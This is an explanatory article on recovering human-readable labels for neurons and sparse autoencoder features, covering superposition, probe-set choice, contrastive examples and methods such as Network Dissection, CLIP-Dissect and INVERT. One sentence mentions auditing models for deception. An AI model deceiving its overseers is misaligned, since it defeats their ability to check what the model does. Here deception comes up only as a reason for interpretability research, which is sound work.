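# Recovering Human-Readable Labels for Neurons and Learned Features in Neural Networks

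## What a label says about a unit

Label recovery is a task within interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks. A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A trained network has a very large number of small internal parts, many of which react to some inputs but not others. Label recovery means finding the short phrase, such as "dog" or "Arabic script", that best describes what one of these parts reacts to. Researchers do this on vision networks, which take in images, and on language models, which take in text and predict what comes next.

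### Neurons, layers and activations

A tiny network that sorts animal photographs does its arithmetic in stages called layers. The first layer works on the brightness of the pixels, each later layer works on the previous layer's output, and the last layer gives the answer. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight fixed during training, adds up the products and a constant, and in a common design replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that photograph.

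Suppose a neuron in a middle layer receives three numbers, with weights of 2, 1 and −3 and a constant of −1. For a photograph of a spaniel, the incoming numbers are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. The total is 1.8 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 1 = 1.2, so the neuron "fires" with an activation of 1.2. For a pigeon, the incoming numbers are 0, 0.1 and 0.9. The total is −3.6, which is negative, so the activation is zero. If someone runs a thousand photographs through the network and the neuron's high activations are mostly on dogs, "dog" is a natural guess at the label. But the word appears nowhere in the arithmetic, and the three incoming numbers have no names either, since they come from other neurons that somebody would also have to label.

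A language model's input is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neuron has a separate activation at each token. In many vision networks, one detector passes over the whole image and produces a grid of activations. Researchers treat this detector as a single thing, called a channel. A unit is anything inside a network that one might want to label.

### Neurons that seem to mean several things

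Many neurons appear to have more than one meaning, which makes them harder to label. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in a vision model fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars, though Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that a single concept covers both, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

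Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it appears to respond to several unrelated things, and monosemantic if it has one meaning. Whether things appear unrelated depends partly on the observer. For example, a comment under the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical unit whose activation goes up when a system gets warmer and also when two separated gases mix. Both changes increase entropy, but someone who had never heard of entropy would call the unit polysemantic.

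The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction. In a layer with only two neurons, for example, the activations can be plotted as a point on a graph. One arrow from the origin might represent "dog" and another "outdoors", and the further the point lies along an arrow, the more strongly that feature is present. Neither arrow has to line up with a single neuron's axis.

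In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them like the corners of a pentagon.

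This crowding causes false readings. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. Adding a small negative constant and then setting negative totals to zero can remove these false readings, as long as few features are present at once. Real layers have far more room because they have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

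Superposition is possible, but it may not be why neurons in large models look mixed. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result carries over to real networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and point out that finding a polysemantic neuron does not establish superposition as the cause.

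Bricken and colleagues give an example of another cause of polysemanticity. Their model has one neuron that can only be on or off, and it faces four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A perfectly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss (the error that training tries to reduce) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, and superposition can't be the cause because the model has only one neuron. Real language models probably contain monosemantic neurons as well as polysemantic neurons with different causes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clean examples of both monosemantic neurons and superposition.

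### Sparse autoencoder features

If superposition holds, the things that need labels are directions, not individual neurons. Directions also matter because much of a language model's information travels through its residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. No axis is special in the stream's arithmetic, so Elhage and colleagues do not speak of neurons there.

The usual tool for finding directions is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. For each input it takes the activations of one layer (512 numbers, for Bricken and colleagues) and computes a much longer list of feature activations (4,096 in the run they examined most closely). It then tries to rebuild the original numbers as a weighted sum:

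x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the layer's list of activations, b is a constant, each d is one feature's direction, and each f is that feature's activation on this input. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt list while penalizing the sum of the f's. The penalty drives most of them to zero, so only a few features are active on any one input. In this field, a feature to be labelled usually means one of these directions. The sparse autoencoder's features come without names, so the labeller has 4,096 new units to explain.

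Bricken and colleagues found these features much more monosemantic than the underlying neurons, but later results were less encouraging. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how different teams mapped the same model and got different features, and how a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also fire on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no visible connection to religion. Researchers have also regained some interest in neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers that have neurons in the ordinary sense) are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, so labelling methods have to work on both.

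### A label is a prediction

To call a unit a dog unit is to predict that it will fire on pictures of dogs, including untested ones, and on nothing else. Either part of the prediction can be wrong. Recall tests the first part by measuring the share of inputs fitting the label on which the unit fires, and precision tests the second by measuring the share of the unit's firings that fit the label.

Suppose a unit is tested on ten images of two beagles, a poodle, a greyhound, a wolf, a fox, a horse, a teapot, a bicycle and a lamp. It fires on the beagles, the poodle, the wolf and the fox. Under the label "dog", three of its five firings are correct, so precision is 60%. It fires on three of the four dogs, so recall is 75%. Changing the label to "animal" raises precision to 100% and lowers recall to five out of seven, about 71%, although the unit's activations are the same. Deciding how general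 a label should be is a hard problem.

The example treats firing as yes-or-no, but activations vary in strength, and how well a label fits can depend on which strengths are counted. Bricken and colleagues ran this kind of check on a feature they labelled "Arabic script". Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the model's training text and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The 81% is the label's precision, which they call specificity. Precision is only 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5.

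Recall was weaker. In a random sample, the feature missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired in those places. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with an independent score for Arabic script. The label is good but has known gaps, so "this feature fires on Arabic" would be slightly too strong.

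### Input side and output side

The discussion so far has been about a unit's input side, or what makes it fire. A unit also has an output side, which is the effect its firing has on the network's answer. The Arabic feature's label fits both. When Bricken and colleagues set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When they pinned it at its highest observed value while the model was continuing a list of numbers, the text changed in line with the label.

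The inputs that activate a unit don't always match its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. When it fires, the model becomes more likely to write about war. "Business competition" is a fair label for the feature's inputs and "war" for its effect on the output. Together, the labels suggest that the feature promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither label conveys alone.

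Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared ways of writing labels. Labels based on the inputs that activate a feature most were better at predicting what activates it, while labels based on the words it promotes were better at predicting its effect on the model's text. The gaps were often large, up to 15–30%, and labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

Some units are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a feature that fires wherever the next word is likely to have something to do with reputation. The passages before such a word can be about almost anything, so a label based on them would be long and vague, while the effect on the output is simple. At the other extreme, some features mostly respond to the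 current word. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) identifies these by measuring what share of a feature's top activating tokens are also among the tokens its direction most promotes.

### What labels are for

Which side matters depends on what the label is for. An auditor looking for deception in a model wants to know what happens inside it because, as Barez and colleagues argue, behavioural tests can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot verify that it lacks one. Other researchers trace circuits, the chains of units that together carry out part of a computation. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that Anthropic researchers used this kind of tracing to find that their model Claude had settled on "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the line that ends with the word. Such findings depend on correct labels for the features in the circuit. Labels can also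 expose spurious cues, such as when a network has learned to recognise a dog breed's usual background instead of the dog. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe an experiment in which MAIA, an automated agent that proposes and tests labels, picked out neurons that tracked a dog breed whatever the background. A simple classifier that used only those neurons beat one that used all of them.

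### Units with and without an answer key

For some units, researchers know the correct label in advance. An image classifier has one neuron in its last layer for each class it can name. Training pushed the beagle neuron towards high activations on beagles and low ones on everything else, so its label is "beagle". Researchers can also build units with known labels. Atkinson and Feucht describe a test in which experimenters took a phrase such as "contains sarcasm", made a function whose output rises the more closely a text matches that phrase, and checked whether a labelling method could recover the phrase. Researchers can run a method on either kind of unit without giving it the label, then mark its answer right or wrong.

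The answer key gives the unit's correct label, but the unit may still behave imperfectly. A beagle neuron may fire on a basset hound, or fire much more strongly on some beagles than on others. Atkinson and Feucht report that one use of MAIA was to look for class neurons that respond more strongly to one subset of their class.

Neurons in the middle of a network and the features of a sparse autoencoder have no predefined meanings against which to check a label. A researcher can propose a label and test how well it predicts activations on fresh inputs, but several labels may do about equally well. Even the prediction can be hard to check. Bricken and colleagues say they picked the Arabic feature partly because it was easy. The Unicode standard defines which characters count as Arabic script, but no comparable standard defines which passages count as being about fantasy games, another topic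 their features covered. A unit may also have no good label. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network uses consistently but that have no natural description in human language.

A method's labels can be checked directly only on units whose correct label is known, but auditors care mostly about the other units. Training forced the beagle neuron to match a category that people already had a word for, and nothing required this of a neuron six layers earlier. A perfect record on class neurons would show that a method can find a category that was deliberately trained in, which is easier than naming whatever a hidden neuron has picked up.

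## Choosing the inputs from which the label is drawn

Because the correct label isn't known in advance, a labeller has to work from examples. Researchers run a collection of inputs, called the probe set, through the network and record the unit's activation on each one. They then pick a few dozen of these inputs for a person or a model to read, and the label can only reflect what is in that selection.

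*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) formally defines how well a concept fits a unit. The definition covers every input the network might receive, so a probe set gives only an estimate. In the simplest version, the estimate is the share of probe inputs on which the unit and the concept agree, meaning that both are present or both absent. If a unit and the label "dog" agree on 930 of 1,000 photographs, the estimate is 93%. The estimate would change slightly with another 1,000 photographs of the same sort, and could change greatly if the photographs were of a different sort.

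### Which probe set

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much a neuron's label can depend on the inputs chosen. They treated each of the 768 numbers that the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, produces for a sentence as a neuron, and read the sentences on which each neuron was most active.

The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly differed between text collections. Among questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they opened with a date, as in a sentence about a football club's plans for a stadium. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have confidently labeled the neuron, but the label would have varied with the collection.

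The team gathered 624,712 sentences from four collections and asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten, without telling them whether a set held the sentences that most activated a neuron or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets and only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, so neuron 221 was not unusual.

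The annotators also read the top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and found patterns 82% of the time. A pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron stands for anything.

The researchers explain this mostly by geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences furthest in any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its numbers. The furthest Quora sentences and the furthest Wikipedia sentences in a direction are therefore two unrelated groups of neighbours. Annotators also added some noise. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions.

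Some meanings did hold across collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. In any single collection, 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four collections, which is still far above chance.

They advised testing every label on several datasets. A single mixed dataset offers partial protection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its top prompts from the Pile, a large collection of smaller text datasets, and each neuron's prompts came from at least two of them. According to the paper, the illusion could still return if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

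A probe set can also contain too few inputs that activate a given feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* ran 10 million tokens of web text through Google's Gemma 2 9B and a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer. On average, 30% of the features in a layer fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoder's training text, the shares fell to 15% and 1%. An autoencoder with 16,000 features had fewer that rarely fired, so the problem grows with autoencoder size.

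### Strongest activations or the whole range

After choosing a probe set, the labeller selects some of the inputs on which the unit fires, usually those that activate it most strongly. If a feature fires on 10,000 tokens, its 40 strongest examples are 0.4% of those tokens, and they may resemble each other much more than they resemble the rest.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compared three ways of choosing the passages from which a label is written, using more than 500 features. Llama 3.1 70B wrote each label from 40 short passages, which were either the ones that activated the feature most strongly, a random sample of all those on which it fired, or an equal number from each slice of its activation range. The researchers then tested each label on 100 passages on which the feature did not fire and 100 on which it did, taking ten from each tenth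 of the range.

The median detection score, which measures how well a judge given only the label can pick out the passages on which the feature fires, was 0.72 for labels from the strongest passages and 0.74 for labels from either the random draw or the slices. Random labels got 0.51. On a stricter test on individual tokens, the medians were 0.73 for the strongest passages, 0.76 for the random draw and 0.77 for the slices. The strongest passages did best on a third measure, which compared the text of the label with that of the passages, scoring 0.70 against 0.66 and 0.68 for the other two. On average, then, the choice of passages makes only a small difference to the scores.

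The choice of inputs can matter a great deal for a single feature. One feature's strongest passages were about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, and the label written from them described that concept. A wider sample also contained "buff", "buffs" and the television character "Buffy". Including these in the label raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The feature probably responds to the letters "buff", and its strongest passages happened to suggest a concept.

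For another feature, the strongest passages produced a better label than the random draw. They were about food, often leftovers, and a label describing that topic scored 0.89. The random draw included so many weaker examples that the model produced a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, hardly better than chance. Researchers still disagree about whether weak activations like these are part of a unit's meaning or only noise.

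Labels written from the strongest passages were generally better at rejecting text on which the feature was silent and worse at recognising text on which it fired weakly. The test passages were drawn evenly from the whole range, which favours labels written from the whole range. Testing only on the strongest passages, as much earlier work did, would not have revealed the weakness.

Neither sample always gives the better label, so it makes sense to write one label from each and keep the one that better predicts activations on new inputs. The researchers estimate that labelling a million features costs about $200, so writing two labels is affordable. Adding more passages helps less. Going from 10 to 40 raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, and going to 60 gave no further gain.

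### Near misses

Top inputs can also share something unrelated to why the unit fires. Suppose a unit detects cardboard cartons, and the probe set contains many photographs of cats sitting in them. The top images will be full of cats, so "cat" will look like the obvious label. A photograph of a cat with no carton can test that label, because if the unit doesn't fire, "cat" is wrong. Researchers call such lookalikes contrastive examples. More top images won't help, because they will have cats in them too.

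*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduces FALCON, which labels a unit in a vision network by comparing the images that activate it most with similar images that don't. FALCON crops each top image to the region that drives the unit and finds captions for the crop with CLIP, a model that gives an image and a matching caption similar lists of numbers. It then ranks the words in those captions. To find the comparison images, it searches for ones on which the unit stays below its average activation while the rest of the layer behaves much as it does on the top images. It discards any word that also turns up for these images.

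One unit's ranked words were "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". The lookalikes were also white dogs, so the method discarded "white" and "dog". The remaining words describe the komondor, a breed whose coat hangs in cords. A method that kept only the highest-scoring word would have labelled the unit "white".

In a survey covering 115 units, people preferred FALCON's words to those of two older methods 86% of the time. However, the survey asked which words fitted the top images but not the lookalikes, which is the same criterion FALCON uses to choose its words.

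Deleting words outright is crude, because a word can be partly relevant. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, replaced deletion with subtraction. For each of a unit's 30 top images, they find the most similar image that activates the unit less than its average does. Both images have a CLIP embedding, the list of numbers that CLIP assigns to an image. From the embedding p of the top image, the method removes what it has in common with the embedding n of the lookalike:

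v = p − γ (p·n) n

Here p·n measures the overlap between the two, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much of it to remove. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, one for "carton" and one for "cat", the top image might be (0.6, 0.8) and the lookalike, a cat on its own, (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "cat" scores higher. The overlap is 0.8, so with γ = 1 the result is (0.6, 0) and "carton" scores higher. The method sums the results for all 30 pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and chooses the label whose embedding best fits the total.

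Bouanani and colleagues tried this on 200 units from each of four vision models. They had an image generator draw pictures from each label and measured how strongly the unit fired on them, as a share of its highest activation on the probe set. For one standard image classifier, the average was 34.4% with the subtraction and 28.2% for SemanticLens, the method they extended. Across all four models, the relative gain was 14% over SemanticLens and 6% over the next-best method. A method that fits labels to the whole activation range did better on a different measure, the correlation between label and activation over real photographs. Contrast seems to help most with naming what activates a unit most strongly.

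Some individual corrections are convincing. Other methods labelled one unit "spider" or "garden spider", but the new method labelled it "spider web". The image that activated the unit fifth most strongly showed a web with no spider in it.

The subtraction can also remove too much. For a unit that fires on elephants, the lookalikes were other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting what they shared removed the animal part of the meaning, and the label became "elephant tree", which is a plant. With half-strength subtraction (γ = 0.5), the label was "African elephant". Full subtraction also removed too much across a dataset of skin lesion photographs, which nearly all look alike. The average similarity between top images and lookalikes was 0.96 out of 1, and with only the dataset's diagnostic names as candidate labels, full subtraction did worse than SemanticLens. Half-strength subtraction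 gave the best result of any method on this dataset when the candidates came from a longer list that a language model had written after seeing both sets of images.

Good lookalikes are harder to find in text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out that most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage that doesn't activate a feature is usually about something unrelated. For example, if a feature fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers, random passages will seldom contain "bank" and so will rarely show that the label "the word bank" is too broad. The paper suggests using passages that activate features with similar directions as the contrasting examples.

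### Units that may not deserve a label

Every method described so far produces a label whether or not the unit has a clear meaning. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) first screen each unit by dividing its 99th-percentile activation on the probe set by its median activation, and label it only if the ratio is above 10. A unit with a median of 0.05 and a 99th percentile of 1.0 has a ratio of 20 and passes. A unit with a median of 0.4 and a 99th percentile of 1.2 has a ratio of 3, which suggests it has no strong preference for anything.

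For units that pass, the method clusters the top 20 images, proposes concepts for each cluster, and has an image generator draw pictures of each concept. It then measures the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the probe images do. For one neuron, the share was 26% for the candidate label "small round beards" and 98% for "curly dense coat".

On a standard image classifier, the average rate was 86%, against 58% for the best earlier method. Much of the gain comes from leaving out some labels and units. The method drops every label whose rate is below the average and then averages the rest. Without this verification step the average rate was 73%, and without the screening of units it was 78%. Varying the threshold between 4 and 12 made almost no difference.

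A unit that detects outdoor scenes would have a high median activation on a probe set full of landscapes, so it could fail the ratio test even if its label is good. A typical sparse autoencoder feature is inactive on most inputs, so its median is zero and the ratio can't be calculated.

Kalibhat and colleagues also screened units, and only about 20% of those in the networks they studied fired strongly on more than ten images. For some of these units, the images still had no visible theme, and labelling units in pairs sometimes worked better. For example, one unit fired on both fly agaric mushrooms and coral, and another on both rockets and morel mushrooms, but the images that activated both units showed only morels.

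### Signs that the sample misled the labeller

- A second probe set, from a different source, suggests a different label.
- All the top inputs come from one website, one genre or one part of the collection.
- The same inputs top the list for many units. In the Quora collection, the most unusual 1% of sentences took 48% of all top-ten places, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 lists.
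- Readers find patterns just as easily in the top inputs for random directions.
- The label predicts the strongest activations well and the middling ones badly.
- The label also fits lookalikes on which the unit is silent.

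## Matching a unit to a fixed list of concepts

The oldest automatic way to label a unit starts from a prepared list of concepts. A program scores the unit against every concept on the list and returns the best match, so the label always comes from the list. These methods differ mainly in the information they need about the probe set and in how they score a match.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored each channel of a vision network on how well its activations outline a known concept. This required images with every pixel labeled, so they merged five existing datasets into one, called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, scenes, textures and eleven colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black".

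For each channel, the method works as follows:

1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record the channel's grid of activations for each.
2. Set a threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of grid positions across the whole dataset.
3. Stretch each grid to the size of the annotated image and mark every pixel above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask, M.
4. Compare M with the mask L of each concept, adding up pixels over all the images.
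5. Keep the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Suppose the unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the mask for "lamp" covers 1,500, and they share 400. The union is 1,000 + 1,500 − 400 = 2,100 pixels, so the IoU is 400/2,100, or about 0.19. Precision is 40% and recall is 27%. The IoU is lower than either because its denominator includes both false positives and false negatives.

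In 2017 the method found a fitting label for roughly half the units in the best layer of a scene-recognising version of AlexNet, an early image classifier. People could describe 194 of the 256 units in that layer, the last convolutional layer, and raters accepted the method's label for 71% of those, or about 138 units. In the first layer, people could describe 57 of 96 units, and raters accepted the label for 37% of those, or about 21. The method did worse on textures. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 75% of the labels for object units but only 39% for texture units (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*).

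Bau and colleagues also tested whether concepts match individual channels better than random mixtures of channels. They replaced AlexNet's 256 last-layer channels with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures kept all the information in the layer, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. This seems to conflict with Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that annotators saw patterns in random directions in BERT as readily as in neurons. However, the two studies differed in both network and measurement. Annotators read only the top ten sentences, while IoU is computed over the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues show a random mixture whose top images make it look like a consistent head detector, but its IoU for "head" is lower than that of the best single unit.

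*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and notes that even the best units in the original work reach only about 0.30. Bau and colleagues say that moving the cut-off changes how many units get a label but not how networks rank against each other. The cut-off is therefore reasonable for comparing networks, but passing it is weak evidence that any one label is right. Researchers still use it, and in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), 407 of 512 directions learned from an image classifier's activations met the cut-off.

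The activation threshold is part of the reason for the low scores. It limits the unit's mask to about 0.5% of all pixels, so if a concept covers 5% of them, even a unit that fires only on the concept can't score above 0.005/0.05, or 0.1. A useful detector can therefore have a low score. Bau, Zhu and colleagues found a unit in a scene classifier that matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09 (*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, 2020). On a different set of photographs, a simple threshold on this unit separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

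They also took the concept masks from a segmentation model, a network that outlines things in photographs. This removed the need for hand-annotated probe images and raised the number of concepts to 1,825, but the list is still limited to what the segmentation model can outline.

An overlap between masks doesn't show that the network uses the unit to recognise the concept, so "Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network" (2020) tested this by switching units off. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. This supports the labels better than overlap does, because it connects what the units respond to with how the network uses them.

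### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

One concept is often too crude a label. Network Dissection labeled one unit "bullring", but *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) showed that the unit fires on sports fields and courts in general, except football fields. The paper's method keeps the masks, the threshold and the IoU, but allows the label to be a logical formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". This formula's mask covers every pixel of water or river that isn't also blue, and its IoU with the unit's mask is computed as before.

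Mu and Andreas had 1,105 concepts and three ways to attach a new one (AND, OR, AND NOT), which gives about 12 billion ways to write a formula of length three. That is too many to try, so they used beam search, which keeps only a few good candidates at each stage. It scores all the single concepts, keeps the ten best, combines each of these with every concept in all three ways (about 33,000 new formulas) and again keeps the ten best. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes a version that ranks the old candidates together with the new ones, so the search can still return a short formula. The search can miss the best formula if its early parts score too low to stay in the ten. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that always finds the best one.

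Longer formulas fit better. Over the 512 units in a scene classifier's last convolutional layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some of this gain is automatic, because a higher limit still allows the shorter formulas, so the best score can't go down. The labels also began to distinguish units from each other, which is more telling. With single concepts, 15 units shared the label "pool table", and only 42% of the labels in use belonged to just one unit, compared with 97% at length three.

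The formulas also predicted some of the classifier's mistakes. The unit for water that isn't blue counted towards the class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas turned the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the classifier changed its answer to "grotto".

Long formulas, however, are hard to read. The full label for the "bullring" unit has ten terms, and the reader has to work out what terms such as "volleyball court" and "batter's box" have in common. Mu and Andreas did this by hand for 128 units and judged that 88 had picked up some meaningful combination, while 40 fired on at least some unrelated things. Of the 88, 28 had formulas that looked like nonsense, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The pictures showed that this unit detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. A string of unrelated words joined by OR can therefore mean either that a unit is polysemantic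 or that it has one plain meaning missing from the list, and somebody has to check the images to tell which.

The method also works on text, where the list is much easier to prepare because a program can check whether a word is present. Mu and Andreas applied it to a language model that takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron fired mainly when the second sentence contained "nobody", and it made the model more likely to predict "contradiction". In one example, the first sentence described three women preparing a meal. When they changed the second from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model wrongly predicted a contradiction.

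The formulas for vision units describe only the top 0.5% of activations, because the unit's mask leaves out the rest. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) group a unit's activations into several ranges and search for a formula for each. The resulting description is more complete but longer.

### CLIP in place of labelled images

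Adding a concept to Broden means finding pictures of it and outlining it in each one. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this work by using CLIP's embeddings to match words to images, so the probe images need no annotations and the concept list can be any set of words. The paper used the 20,000 most common English words.

The method first builds a table P with a row for each probe image and a column for each word. Each entry is the overlap between the image's embedding and the word's:

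P(image, word) = I · T

It then runs the same images through the network under study and averages each unit's grid of activations to get one value per image. The unit's label is the word whose column best matches these values.

Most of the difficulty is in the word "matches". Plain cosine similarity between the column and the list of activations did badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The best of the four functions that Oikarinen and Weng tried is called SoftWPMI, short for soft weighted pointwise mutual information:

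score(t) = Σ log(1 + m(x) · (p(t|x) − 1)) − λ log p(t)

Here p(t|x) is the probability that CLIP assigns to word t for image x, out of all the words on the list, and m(x) is the confidence that image x is one of the unit's examples. It falls from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all the others. If a word fits an image perfectly, that image adds log 1 = 0 to the word's score. If the word doesn't fit at all, the image adds log(1 − m), which is about −6.2 for the strongest image and −3.5 for the hundredth. A few odd images therefore count against a word without ruling it out, although a single image that didn't fit at all would do so if m were exactly 1.

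The last term, −λ log p(t) with λ set to 1, penalizes words that fit almost anything. The method estimates p(t) by checking how well the word describes the top images of the other units in the layer. A word like "photo" would describe them all well, so the penalty removes most of its advantage.

CLIP-Dissect labelled every unit in five layers of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in just under four minutes. Network Dissection took more than four hours on the same hardware, and the compositional search more than fourteen. CLIP-Dissect also did better than Network Dissection on class neurons. But averaging a unit's activation grid discards where in the image it fired, which makes local patterns such as edges harder to name. How well CLIP represents the images also limits the quality of the labels, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that the method may fail on a network that classifies astronomical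 pictures.

### Ranking concepts with INVERT

Many datasets have a label for each image but no outlines. INVERT, which Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, needs only these. It scores a concept by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random image without it:

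AUC = (pairs in which the image with the concept scores higher) / (all pairs of one image with and one without)

Suppose a unit's activations are 0.9 and 0.4 on two pictures of dogs, and 0.6, 0.1 and 0 on three other pictures. The dog picture has the higher activation in five of the six pairs that match a dog picture with another picture, so the AUC for "dog" is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1, and a unit whose activations are unrelated to dogs gets about 0.5. The AUC doesn't require an activation threshold. INVERT can also build formulas with a beam search like Mu and Andreas's, and is faster because it combines one label per image instead of whole masks.

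The AUC is equivalent to the statistic in the Mann–Whitney test, a standard check of whether two groups of numbers differ by more than chance. INVERT can therefore give each label a p-value, which Network Dissection does not provide for its small IoUs. For one unit in a vision transformer (a newer type of image model), a poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's labels had p-values below 0.005.

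The test is better at rejecting a bad label than at confirming a good one. Bykov and colleagues use the usual significance level of 0.05, and their list for the ImageNet photographs has 1,473 concepts. Even if a unit's activations were random, about 70 of these concepts would pass by chance, and the label is whichever concept on the list scores best.

AUC also barely penalizes a label that is too narrow. Take 1,000 photographs, 50 of them dogs and 10 of those beagles, and a unit that fires only on dogs, and no more strongly on beagles than on other dogs. The AUC for "dog" is 1. For "beagle", each beagle outranks all 950 photographs without dogs and on average half of the 40 other dogs, so the AUC is 970/990, or 0.98. The IoU, computed over whole photographs instead of pixels, is 1 for "dog" and 10/50 = 0.2 for "beagle". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested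 whether common scores drop when a correct concept is corrupted by randomly removing some of its labels or adding wrong ones. IoU passed both tests, but AUC did not. Bykov and colleagues themselves noticed that the highest AUC usually went to a single class with few images. INVERT can require a minimum concept size, which produces more general labels but lowers the AUC somewhat.

### A weighted sum of concepts

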